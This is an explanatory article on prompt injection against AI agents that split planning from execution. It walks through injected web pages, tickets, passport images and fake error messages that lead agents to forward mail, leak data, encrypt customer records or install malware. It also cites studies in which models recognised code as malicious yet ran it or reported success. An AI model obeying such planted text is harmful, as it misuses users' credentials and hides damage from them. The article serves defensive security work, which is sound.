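# Prompt injection across the planner and executor split in AI agents, and whether executors can check intent

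## Planners, executors and the meaning of intent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, decides what to do next and other software carries it out. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. Many agents divide the work between a planner and an executor. The planner is the language model that reads the request and the results so far and picks the next step. The executor, which can be ordinary code or a second model, holds the passwords and payment details and performs the step. If injected text takes over the planner, the executor is the last component that could refuse, and much recent security research is about what it would have to check. The usual answer is "intent", which has several meanings in this research.

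### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To affect anything else, it needs tools, which are functions that other programs offer to it. Each tool has a name and takes arguments, such as the page to fetch, the address to email or the amount to pay. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Its designers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the context. They also recommend that a human always be able to deny a call.

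Most tools worth attacking require a credential, which is anything a service accepts as permission to act, such as a password, a logged-in session, a card number, or an API key (a long string that a program sends with its requests). In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity. Any person or program that obtains one can use it.

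Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that connects the model to its tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn.

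Suppose an office worker types "reorder toner from the cheapest approved supplier, up to $400". With planner and executor marked, the loop runs as follows:

1. **Request.** The program records the sentence and passes it to the planner.
2. **Plan.** The planner settles on a next step, here looking up what an approved supplier charges.
3. **Proposed action.** The planner emits an exact operation with its arguments: fetch the page at this address.
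4. **Execution.** The executor runs the operation, perhaps after some checks, using whatever credentials it needs.
5. **Result.** The text of the supplier's page comes back, and the program adds it to the planner's prompt.
6. **Next plan.** The planner reads everything so far and chooses again, until it proposes a purchase and then reports that the toner is on its way.

Untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written, enters mainly at step 5. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on agent security, that the planner also reads its tools' descriptions, which third parties may have supplied, and memory from earlier sessions. In Bolin's account, each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, so a hostile line on the first supplier's page is still in the prompt when the planner decides where to send the money, at least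 until the program condenses the conversation to save space.

### Why builders separate planning from execution

Every agent has the split in a weak sense, since a model can only emit text and other code must act on it. Agents differ in where the credentials sit. *Scaling Managed Agents*, a 2026 Anthropic engineering post by Martin, Cemaj and Cohen, explains why the company moved the "brain" of its hosted agents (the model and the loop around it) out of the container where the "hands" run code and edit files. Several of the reasons were unrelated to attackers. When a container failed, the session was lost, and every session had to wait for a container to start even if it never used one. After the change, the median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%.

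The security reason was that code written by the model ran in the same environment as the credentials, so an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". Anthropic's engineers now keep access tokens for custom tools in a vault. The model sends its tool call to a proxy, which fetches the credential and contacts the outside service. An attacker who takes over the model can no longer steal the token but can still have the model ask the proxy to use it.

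Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, draws on older systems security to argue that the part of an agent that reasons should be unable to execute, with an independent validator between reasoning and execution. His main precedent is OpenSSH, the remote-login software, which Provos, Friedl and Honeyman divided into a small privileged monitor and an unprivileged process that communicates with it through a defined interface. Breaking into the unprivileged process does not by itself give an attacker the monitor's powers. The analogy is good but less exact than it looks, because OpenSSH's monitor handles a short list of well-defined requests, while an agent's executor may have to send any email or buy any product, and most of what it could do is sometimes legitimate.

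Some designs divide the work further. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a planner that drafts actions, a gate that decides whether to allow each one, an executor that re-checks the approval before running anything, and an auditor that reviews the log afterwards. Practice lags behind these designs. In most deployments, credentials still travel through the agent itself, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*.

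### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how developers build prompts. They combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single text, then treat the model's output as if a firm boundary had separated the two. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process.

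His title compares prompt injection to an attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the server runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by passing the visitor's input through a channel that the database never interprets as a command. An LLM has no such channel, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, regardless of who wrote it. Training can make a model much less likely to obey planted text, and Willison's (2026) running log of these attacks includes both recent models that withstood thousands of attempts and new attacks that worked. David C thinks developers may never eliminate the problem and should design for the risk that remains.

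Designers of executors mostly assume that the planner is hijacked, meaning that injected text steers its decisions. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) treat the planner as compromised in every attack they test, free to propose any action with any justification. This assumption is pessimistic for today's best models, but it is the right one for judging an executor, because an executor's checks matter only when the planner has already failed.

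### The confused deputy

The executor's problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

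Nobody had broken in, and the permission check had followed its rules. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority: the user's, for writing the user's output, and its own licence, for writing statistics. It was meant to use each for its own job, but "had no way of expressing these intents", and the operating system accepted whichever authority was enough to open the file. Security engineers took the term "confused deputy" from this story, and use it for a program that someone tricks into using authority they lack themselves.

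Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler declare which authority it was using, and soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. This is close to the principle of least privilege, under which a component gets only the authority its present task needs.

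*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI agent that operates a web browser a textbook confused deputy. The agent holds the user's cookies, sessions and stored passwords, but it cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions on the page. When the agent is split, the planner can mistake the page's instructions for the user's, while the executor holds the credentials. The executor receives calls from the same planner in the same format, whether they began with the user or with a hostile web page. Nik Kale, an engineer writing in SC Media's *After the identity fix*, observes that identity checks establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it.

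### Three meanings of "intent"

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions". The question appears in Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and it is hard to answer before deciding whose intent is at issue. "Planner intent" can refer to any of the following:

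- **The user's request**: what the user actually asked for, as the program recorded it before the agent read any outside content.
- **The declared intent**: the planner's own statement of what it is trying to do, which may be false.
- **The proposed action**: the exact operation and arguments that the planner sends for execution.

Papers in the field use "intent" for different items on this list, and sometimes for something not on it. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, a draft that Jiang, Li and colleagues submitted to the internet standards body IETF, defines intent as a statement of desired outcomes that leaves out how to reach them. This is closest to the user's request, although an application or another agent can also originate an intent. The draft calls the eventual tool call an "invocation", and a divergence between the intent and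 what the system does "drift". In *KAIJU* (2026), intent is an integer that most people would call a permission level. Whoever starts the task sets it to 0 for observing, 1 for operating or 2 for an explicit override, and the model cannot influence it.

An executor could check the proposed action against the user's request because it can obtain both without relying on the planner's description. In the threat model of Irshad and colleagues, the attacker can write on web pages but cannot alter the request the user typed. The proposed action is what the executor is about to run. If the planner describes a $210 purchase but sends an order for $390, the executor can examine the order itself and find the $390 that the card will be charged.

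The declared intent has neither advantage. It comes from the same model, reading the same poisoned prompt, as the action it is supposed to explain. A hijacked planner can attach "ordering toner from the cheapest approved supplier" to any action, so the statement's consistency with the user's request is no evidence about the action itself. Zheng and Yang accordingly write that the planner's explanation is "never treated as authority". Declarations still have some use as evidence of faults. *AgentKernel* (2026) includes a component that compares an agent's plan with a trace of what ran, which exposes skipped steps and operations that the model reported but never performed, although a careful attacker will make the statement and the action agree.

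### Hashes and digital signatures

Many of the proposed remedies record a request or an approval and rely on it later, so they need a way to show that nobody has altered it in between. A hash function turns a file or message of any length into a short, fixed-length string, often called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Designers choose the function so that finding two inputs with the same digest is impractical. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the gate stores a file's digest when it approves the file, and both the gate and the executor recompute it before the file runs. If someone has swapped the file, the digests differ.

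A digest does not show who made it, but a digital signature can, within limits. The signer combines the message with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. Verification fails if the message has changed or if a different key produced the signature. In the proposals that use it, signed intent is a record of a goal and its limits with such a signature attached. The signature ties the record to a key but does not make the record true, which matters a lot when the signer is a planner.

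### The toner order and three attacks on it

The office has two approved suppliers. One quotes $210 for the toner and the other $390. The executor holds the company card, to pay, and the login for the office mailbox, to deal with order confirmations. If all goes well the planner compares the two prices and proposes one purchase, at $210, for delivery to the office. Now suppose that an attacker has planted text on a page that the planner reads while it compares prices. The text could steer the planner towards any of these:

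| Attack | What the planner proposes | What the executor must know to object |
|---|---|---|
| Extra action | The correct $210 order, plus a rule that forwards the office's incoming mail to an outside address | That nothing in the request concerns mail settings |
| Altered argument | The $210 order, with delivery to an address the attacker chose | The office's real address |
| Steered choice | An order from the other approved supplier, at $390 | That the same toner was available for $210 |

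The planner's declared intent can be word for word the same in every row, and the same as in the honest case.

The extra action is the easiest to catch by comparing it with the request, because the user asked for toner and creating a forwarding rule is a different kind of operation. An executor that checks only whether the mailbox login is valid will still create the rule. The altered argument is harder to catch this way, because the operation, supplier and price are all correct and the user never mentioned an address. The executor can detect the change only if it has the correct address from a source the attacker cannot write to, such as the company's own records.

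The steered choice is harder for the executor to catch because the supplier is on the approved list, the price is under $400 and the toner arrives at the office. The purchase breaks the user's instruction, since $390 is not the cheapest price, but the executor cannot tell that from the request alone. It would need the $210 quote, and quotes come from suppliers' pages and emails, the same kind of material that carried the attack. It would also have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as the cheaper supplier being out of stock, and the attacker might have planted that same explanation for the planner to read.

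## How a hijacked planner uses the executor's credentials

The extra action should be the easiest of the three attacks on the toner order to catch, so it is a useful example to trace through a system that misses it. The attacker only has to put a paragraph on a page that the planner will read, such as a customer review on an approved supplier's site that describes mail forwarding as a routine condition of buying there. This requires no password or contact with the office.

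1. **The page arrives.** The planner asks for the supplier's price and the executor fetches the page. The address belongs to an approved supplier and the connection is encrypted. A malware scanner finds no code, because the attack is a paragraph of English.
2. **The planner reads it.** The program appends the page to the prompt, and the planner takes the planted condition as part of the job. Its current goal exists only in its reading of the prompt, so other software has nothing to compare before and after.
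3. **The planner proposes the rule.** It emits a call to the mail tool with the outside address filled in. The function exists, every argument is present and the address is a real one, so the call is well formed.
4. **The executor attaches the credential.** The office gave the agent an access token, a string that the mail service accepts in place of a password. Each token has a scope, which is the list of operations it permits. This one covers mail rules because the agent uses them to file order confirmations. The token is current and the operation is in scope.
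5. **The mail service creates the rule.** The planner then places the $210 order and reports that the toner is on its way, which is true.

All these checks gave the correct result, but no component compared the new rule with what the office worker typed. The log will show the agent's own account making a mail rule, as it has before.

The security company TrendAI describes three such attacks in *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*. It calls the pattern "return-to-tool" and explains why ordinary defences miss it. A web application firewall scans incoming text for known attack code, and the attacker's text contains none. A sandbox confines the agent to authorised tools, but the attacker needs only those tools. Access control stops an account from touching tables outside its role, but the agent's role already includes the tables the attacker wants.

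### Ways into the planner

Tool results are the most obvious route for injected instructions, and they include much more than web pages. TrendAI's researchers put instructions in a passport image. Text-recognition software extracted the words, so the model received the attacker's text but not the image. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in a document as white text on a white background, in the smallest font available, so that a person opening the file would see nothing odd.

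An attack can persist in the agent's stored memory after the agent has left the page that carried it. Suppose the hijacked planner saves a note that the office has moved to what is actually the attacker's address. When the user orders toner the next month, the false address is already in the prompt, even if nothing the agent fetches that day is malicious. Recording the user's request before the agent reads outside content does not help much, because the false address came from content the agent read a month earlier.

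Tool descriptions also reach the planner before it calls any tool, so a hostile one can steer it from the start. Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a task, carry a similar risk. In one test from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner, and the cleaner's script deletes every cache directory. The harm is harder to spot from the request alone because the user did ask for that skill.

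Finally, a planner may read other agents' reports. Many systems have an orchestrator, a planner that assigns parts of the job to subagents and decides what to do with their answers. If a subagent summarises a hostile page, the orchestrator receives the attacker's claim in the subagent's words, often with no sign of where the claim came from.

### False reports that planners take as fact

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this last route. They distinguish the data that agents pass to one another, such as the contents of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator relies on metadata to choose its next step, so their attack fakes an error. The user asks to see a file, and the file contains what looks like an error message saying that it will open only if it is run as a program. The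 file-reading agent reports this message as the result of its work. To get past the apparent error, the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file.

The team ran the attack on three open-source frameworks for building such systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) in five configurations, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. In the main test, a web page led the system to download a script that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers used three styles of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. They counted a run as a success if the code-running agent would have executed the script.

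Average success rates ranged from 45% to 64% across the five configurations, and one pairing of model and configuration reached 100%. The range is approximate because, for four of the five, the printed average is lower than the mean of the per-model figures beside it. Three styles of injection from earlier research succeeded in 0% to 1% of attempts where the team tried them. Success also depended heavily on how the attack was delivered. When a single page held both the fake error and the script, success fell to about 20% in AutoGen, and a screenshot of the page, with no readable text, worked about a third of the time.

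Triedman and colleagues treat their attack as separate from prompt injection because it targets coordination between agents instead of one agent's reasoning. It is still prompt injection under a broad definition, since a model follows text that an attacker planted. The near-zero baseline is best read as a result about three old templates, but it does show that a system can pass a standard injection test and fail badly against an attacker who imitates its internal messages.

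A refusal by one agent protects the user only if the orchestrator receives it and treats it as final. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the script as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead.

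The same trick could work on the toner order. A page could imitate a checkout failure caused by an outdated delivery address and supply a "corrected" one. The browsing agent would report the failure and the fix, giving the orchestrator a seemingly innocent reason to change the address argument.

### Requests from a peer agent

Lupinacci and colleagues asked whether a model that refuses a harmful command from a user would accept it from another agent. They gave 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, access to a computer's command line and tried to make each install malware. The payload stayed the same while the route changed:

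| Route | Models that installed the malware |
|---|---|
| The command comes directly in the user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| The command is hidden in a document the agent retrieves | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| One agent reads the document and asks a second agent to act | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Llama 4 was the only model to resist the direct command. Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attack in the document test, but all three installed the malware when a peer agent requested it. Five models identified the direct command as malicious and ran it anyway. In the document and peer tests, every model that installed the malware also answered the user's original question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

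The peer test closely resembles a planner and a model-based executor. The calling agent read the document and did not need its own command-line access, while the agent it called was there to carry out instructions. Dividing the job seems to have removed a safeguard, because the model with the dangerous tool no longer saw the suspicious document, only a request from a peer agent.

However, the researchers tried up to six variants of the malicious prompt on each model and called it vulnerable if any of them worked, so 100% does not mean that the models obeyed every time. They also used deliberately simple system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The executing agent's prompt told it that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, which gave it some reason to comply, though the prompt also asked it to work securely.

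Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and a newer test gives mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes a test in which an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent can reach a simulated message board where other agents have left instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none.

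That is a large improvement, and OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures. But the board's authors are strangers, while the peers in the 2025 study belonged to the same system and had a legitimate role in it. OpenAI says its measurements do not cover agents that work for the same user within the same copy of Codex, as a planner and its executor usually do.

### How a label changes who gets to act

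In September 2026, Mao and colleagues studied the orchestrator's side of this trust. Each of their tasks has one orchestrator and four subagents, one with a private, risky goal and three that serve the user. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it must authorise a subagent to make each change. It sees a label for each subagent, which may give the model's name, whether it is a top-tier or a cheaper model, or whether it comes from the orchestrator's own model family. In some tasks, the researchers swapped the labels without changing the models. They ran 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness (the program that runs the loop around the model), which gave 27,826 valid runs.

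The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on execution was smaller, with the risky response governing execution in 18.1% of tasks under truthful labels and 25.3% under reversed ones. A false label is therefore more effective at helping an attacker get a response to the orchestrator than at getting it executed, although an increase of seven percentage points in harmful control is still serious.

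On average, orchestrators in the study acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where they had also received a contradiction from another subagent. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100.0% across systems. When orchestrators could consult as few subagents as they liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. A language model scored the runs, although it agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96.

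Consulting all four agents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. The timing of corrections mattered more. Risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Completed harmful actions stayed in place 96.1% of the time.

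The researchers also tested three defences, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels helped most consistently. Proving that the labels were genuine worsened the final harm score in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in one but by only 0.2 points in another. This would make sense if verifying a subagent's name increases trust in it while its instructions are still poisoned. Results from one model in three harnesses are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a reason to be careful with defences that only verify the speaker's identity.

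### Attacks through approved tools

TrendAI's three cases show what an attacker can do using only the agent's own tools. In the most alarming case, an agent reads new support tickets on a schedule and assigns each a priority, with no human involved. An attacker submits a ticket through the public form. The agent follows the instructions in the ticket and uses the database's built-in encryption to scramble every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker chose. It then sets the ticket's priority as usual. The attack has the same effect as ransomware, but leaves no malicious program for security software to find. The researchers reproduced it on six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

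The passport case is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. A bank customer can only upload a passport and view the details extracted from it, but the agent that extracts them can read and write the whole database. Text hidden in the attacker's passport leads the agent to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, and the confirmation page then displays them. One successful payload never named a tool, and the model selected one without being told which to use. TrendAI generated 200 payloads and tried them on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one payload. This is evidence that the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't tell us much about how often any one model leaks data.

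The remaining case depends on an ordinary software bug. A support agent used a database connector that was supposed to be read-only, but a known flaw let a crafted query get around the restriction. Instructions in a ticket led the agent to read stored login tokens and post them in a reply the attacker could see. The connector's maintainers had retired it in July 2025, but a packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public software library, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026. TrendAI's conclusion that none of its three attacks violated a policy is too strong for this one, because the connector was meant to prevent writing and the agent wrote anyway.

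In each case the agent also had much more authority than its job required. An agent that sets priorities only needs permission to update one column of one table. With that limit, the database would have blocked the encryption attack even if the attacker fully controlled the model. Least privilege would also help the office if it removed the agent's permission to forward mail outside the company. It helps less against the altered argument, because an agent that buys toner must be able to send orders that include an address.

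### Flaws in products on sale

Researchers have found the same weakness in commercial products, including Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code. Microsoft says in the flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, that an attacker with no login could view sensitive information over the network. The record classes the flaw as command injection, the failure to neutralise special elements in a command. The category is an awkward fit because, as David C points out, neutralising such elements cannot completely fix prompt injection.

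Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* explains how the attack worked. The attacker typed instructions into a form field on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. When the agent read the submission, the text overrode its standing instructions, and the agent sent the data out through an email action its builder had connected. Security controls detected the theft but did not block it. Microsoft issued a patch on January 15, 2026, but Claw Times reports that it did not fully stop data from leaking. Capsule Security, which found the Copilot Studio flaw, also reported a prompt injection flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, according to CSO Online (2026). Salesforce responded by requiring a person's confirmation by default when an agent acts by email.

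Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a different route of attack, which the company's researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attack combined a prompt injection carried in a link with two conventional web bugs. One click was enough to steal emails, meeting details and two-step login codes, even though the victim had not asked Copilot to read anything hostile. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that the attacker could reach whatever the victim was allowed to see, because Copilot works with the user's existing permissions. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

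The closest parallel to the toner order is a demonstration in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), in which a simple injection made an agent reveal credit card data and book a trip for $0. The agent was meant to book trips, and only the price in this booking was wrong.

### How often attackers hijack current models

Developers now publish attack success rates, often from tests by Gray Swan, a company that collects successful injections and replays them against new models. The figures below come from the developers' system cards, directly or through press reports.

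| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan, 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, 1 and 200 attempts, no safeguards | 17.8%, 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, per attempt, without and with safeguards | 31.5%, 0.5% | VentureBeat |
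| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Attack success rates are clearly falling. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 5.5% for the previous Claude model, Opus 4.8, on the 15-attempt test where Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0%. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because the attacks and safeguards in their tests may differ.

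Attack success rates also depend heavily on where the model is working. In tests that VentureBeat reported in February 2026, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it had to operate a graphical interface. Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as the model itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on the GPT-5.6 models succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat.

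If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. The gap after a hundred attempts suggests that attacks almost never work in some scenarios but work within a few attempts in others. An attacker who can find the weak scenarios will succeed more often than the average suggests.

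Attackers can also target many agents with a single page. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same rate held for 10,000 agents reading a hostile page, about 21 would follow its instructions. Attacks on real pages may be less effective than those from OpenAI's automated attacker, or more effective once people start to target this model in particular.

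Planners also make harmful proposals without any attacker. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, even when it had a policy on when to ask the user first. An executor that could recognise an unwanted purchase would help in these cases too.

These tests mostly measure flagrant harm. Gray Swan's scenarios for GPT-6 Astra covered data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. The extra action in the toner example fits these categories, and the altered argument probably does too. But the steered choice looks like a normal purchase, so a low score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a planner would resist that kind of steering.

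## Signed statements of intent and what a signature proves

The forwarding rule went through because no component kept a copy of the office worker's sentence and compared the planner's calls with it. In several designs, a program records the goal and its limits, signs the record and sends it with each action, so the executor has something to check besides the planner's account. Most of the protection comes from the executor's comparison with the record after the signature verifies. The designs differ in what the executor compares, who signs the record, and which fields the signature covers.

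### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature ties a record to a key and exposes later changes, but it does not show that the record is recent. An attacker who copies a signed toner order can send it again next week, and the signature will still verify. To stop such replays, designers include an expiry time or a nonce, a value the receiver accepts only once. The signature must cover these fields, and the receiver must check the clock or store the nonces it has accepted.

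Zheng and Yang list several things that a signature doesn't prove. Their example is an adapter, a component that translates an approved action into the format a particular service expects and then signs the result. Its signature doesn't show that the adapter was entitled to do that job, that the chain of approvals began with someone authorized to start it, or that the destination in the output matches the one in the input. A hijacked planner creates a simpler problem, because the key is genuine and the record is intact but the attacker chose the record's contents.

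Signature schemes should also be replaceable, because Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, but not in NIST's post-quantum standards.

### Who holds the key

A planner can "sign" only if software beside it holds a key and signs whatever the model produces. If the planner is hijacked, that software will sign the mail rule, the wrong address or the $390 order just as it would sign a purchase the user requested, so the signature is no evidence that the user wanted the action. It does expose changes that anyone makes to the planner's output afterward, and it helps an investigator establish which agent proposed an action.

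The orchestration code, the ordinary program that runs the agent loop, is a better signer. It receives the worker's sentence before the planner reads any web page, so it can sign a copy that the attacker couldn't have influenced. If it instead signs each tool call as the planner emits it, it is only approving the planner's choices, which the attacker may already have influenced. The code also can't interpret what it signs. The office needs a template, a person or another model to turn "the cheapest approved supplier, up to $400" into a list of permitted operations, and the signature doesn't show whether that list matches the request.

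A signature from the user's own key, which might be stored on a phone, is the best evidence of where a request came from. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, uses such signatures in its payment mandates. Signing helps against an attack that Jiang and colleagues describe, in which a malicious app on the user's device fakes a request from the user. They argue that software should check origin and consent on the device, because a remote service cannot determine which app made the request or whether the user was present.

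However, the user's signature covers only what the user signed. The worker's sentence contains no delivery address, so signing it cannot protect the address. The worker could sign the finished order instead, but by then the planner has filled in the address, and the worker may not notice if it is wrong.

### Capsules that carry a goal

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. It suggests evaluating the "intent capsule", which *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* by Velida quotes it as calling an "emerging pattern". The capsule is a signed envelope that binds the declared goal, constraints and context to each execution cycle. This description leaves open who signs the envelope and whose goal it contains. A capsule that holds the planner's declared intent is worth much less than one that holds the user's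 request.

A separate item in OWASP's list recommends validating both the user's and the agent's intent before any high-impact action, with confirmation if the agent departs from the original task. An executor needs both the capsule, which supplies a reliable copy of the goal, and this validation, which compares the action with that goal. Velida writes that the capsule is invalidated if the goal drifts during execution, but a signature cannot invalidate it in that case. The drift occurs in how the planner interprets the prompt, so the capsule's contents stay the same and its signature still verifies.

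The security company Adversa AI published a Python version of the capsule in *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* in April 2026. It has six fields: the original goal, the user's ID, a timestamp, a list of allowed tools, an autonomy level from 1 to 5, and a list of action patterns that need a person's approval. The signature covers every field except the approval list, so someone who can edit a stored capsule could delete every approval requirement and the signature would still be valid.

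The code never verifies the signature, so the attacker would not need to be that careful. Its checking function looks up the tool's name in the list of allowed tools, then searches a text description of the action for the approval patterns. An attacker with write access could add a tool to the list, and the check would accept it. The function also doesn't check the goal, the autonomy level or the timestamp, so a capsule from last year works as well as a new one.

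The "signature" is a keyed hash, which the code computes by appending a secret to the fields and hashing the result. This can detect tampering, but anyone who can check the hash can also create a valid one. If the executor needs the secret to verify capsules, anyone who breaks into the executor can forge them. With a digital signature, the executor would hold only the public key, which can't be used to forge capsules.

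The code as published could allow all three attacks on the toner order. Suppose the allowed tools are a page fetcher, an ordering tool and a mail tool, since the agent handles order confirmations. The altered address and the $390 purchase both go through the ordering tool, and the code doesn't check the arguments. The forwarding rule goes through the mail tool. The approval pattern "forward" would flag it only if that word appears in the description of the action. The code doesn't specify who writes the description, and if the planner does, a hijacked planner can write "redirect incoming mail". Even when a pattern matches, the function returns "allowed" as true alongside a separate approval flag, which a careless caller could miss.

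This is sample code in a guide, and a developer could easily fix some of its faults by signing every field, verifying the signature before using any of them, and rejecting old capsules. The comparison is harder to fix because someone has to decide which arguments the worker's request permits.

Velida had less need for a capsule because his agent, which answers questions about his own fitness data, has only read-only tools. He suggests that a check could run before each tool call, but a hijacked planner in his system would have no write operation to misuse.

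### A digest that names the operation

Nik Kale's proposal in SC Media is more specific about the signer. When the user makes a request, the orchestration layer, and not the language model, creates a record with four fields:

- **intent_hash**: a hash of the original request combined with the declared operation
- **operation**: the action that the request calls for
- **session_id**: the session in which the user made the request
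- **signature**: the orchestration layer's signature

The record travels with every tool call. The tool checks that it is present, that its signature is valid and that its operation matches what the tool is about to do. If the orchestration code signed "place order" for the toner request, the three attacks would fare as follows:

| Attack | Signed operation | Operation the tool is about to perform | Result |
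|---|---|---|---|
| Extra action | Place order | Create mail rule | Blocked |
| Altered argument | Place order | Place order, to the attacker's address | Passes |
| Steered choice | Place order | Place order, for $390 | Passes |

Blocking the extra action improves on checking that the mailbox login is valid. It would also stop the attack in Kale's example, in which a user asks for a summary of a PDF and hidden text leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. The altered argument still passes because the digest includes the operation's name but none of its details.

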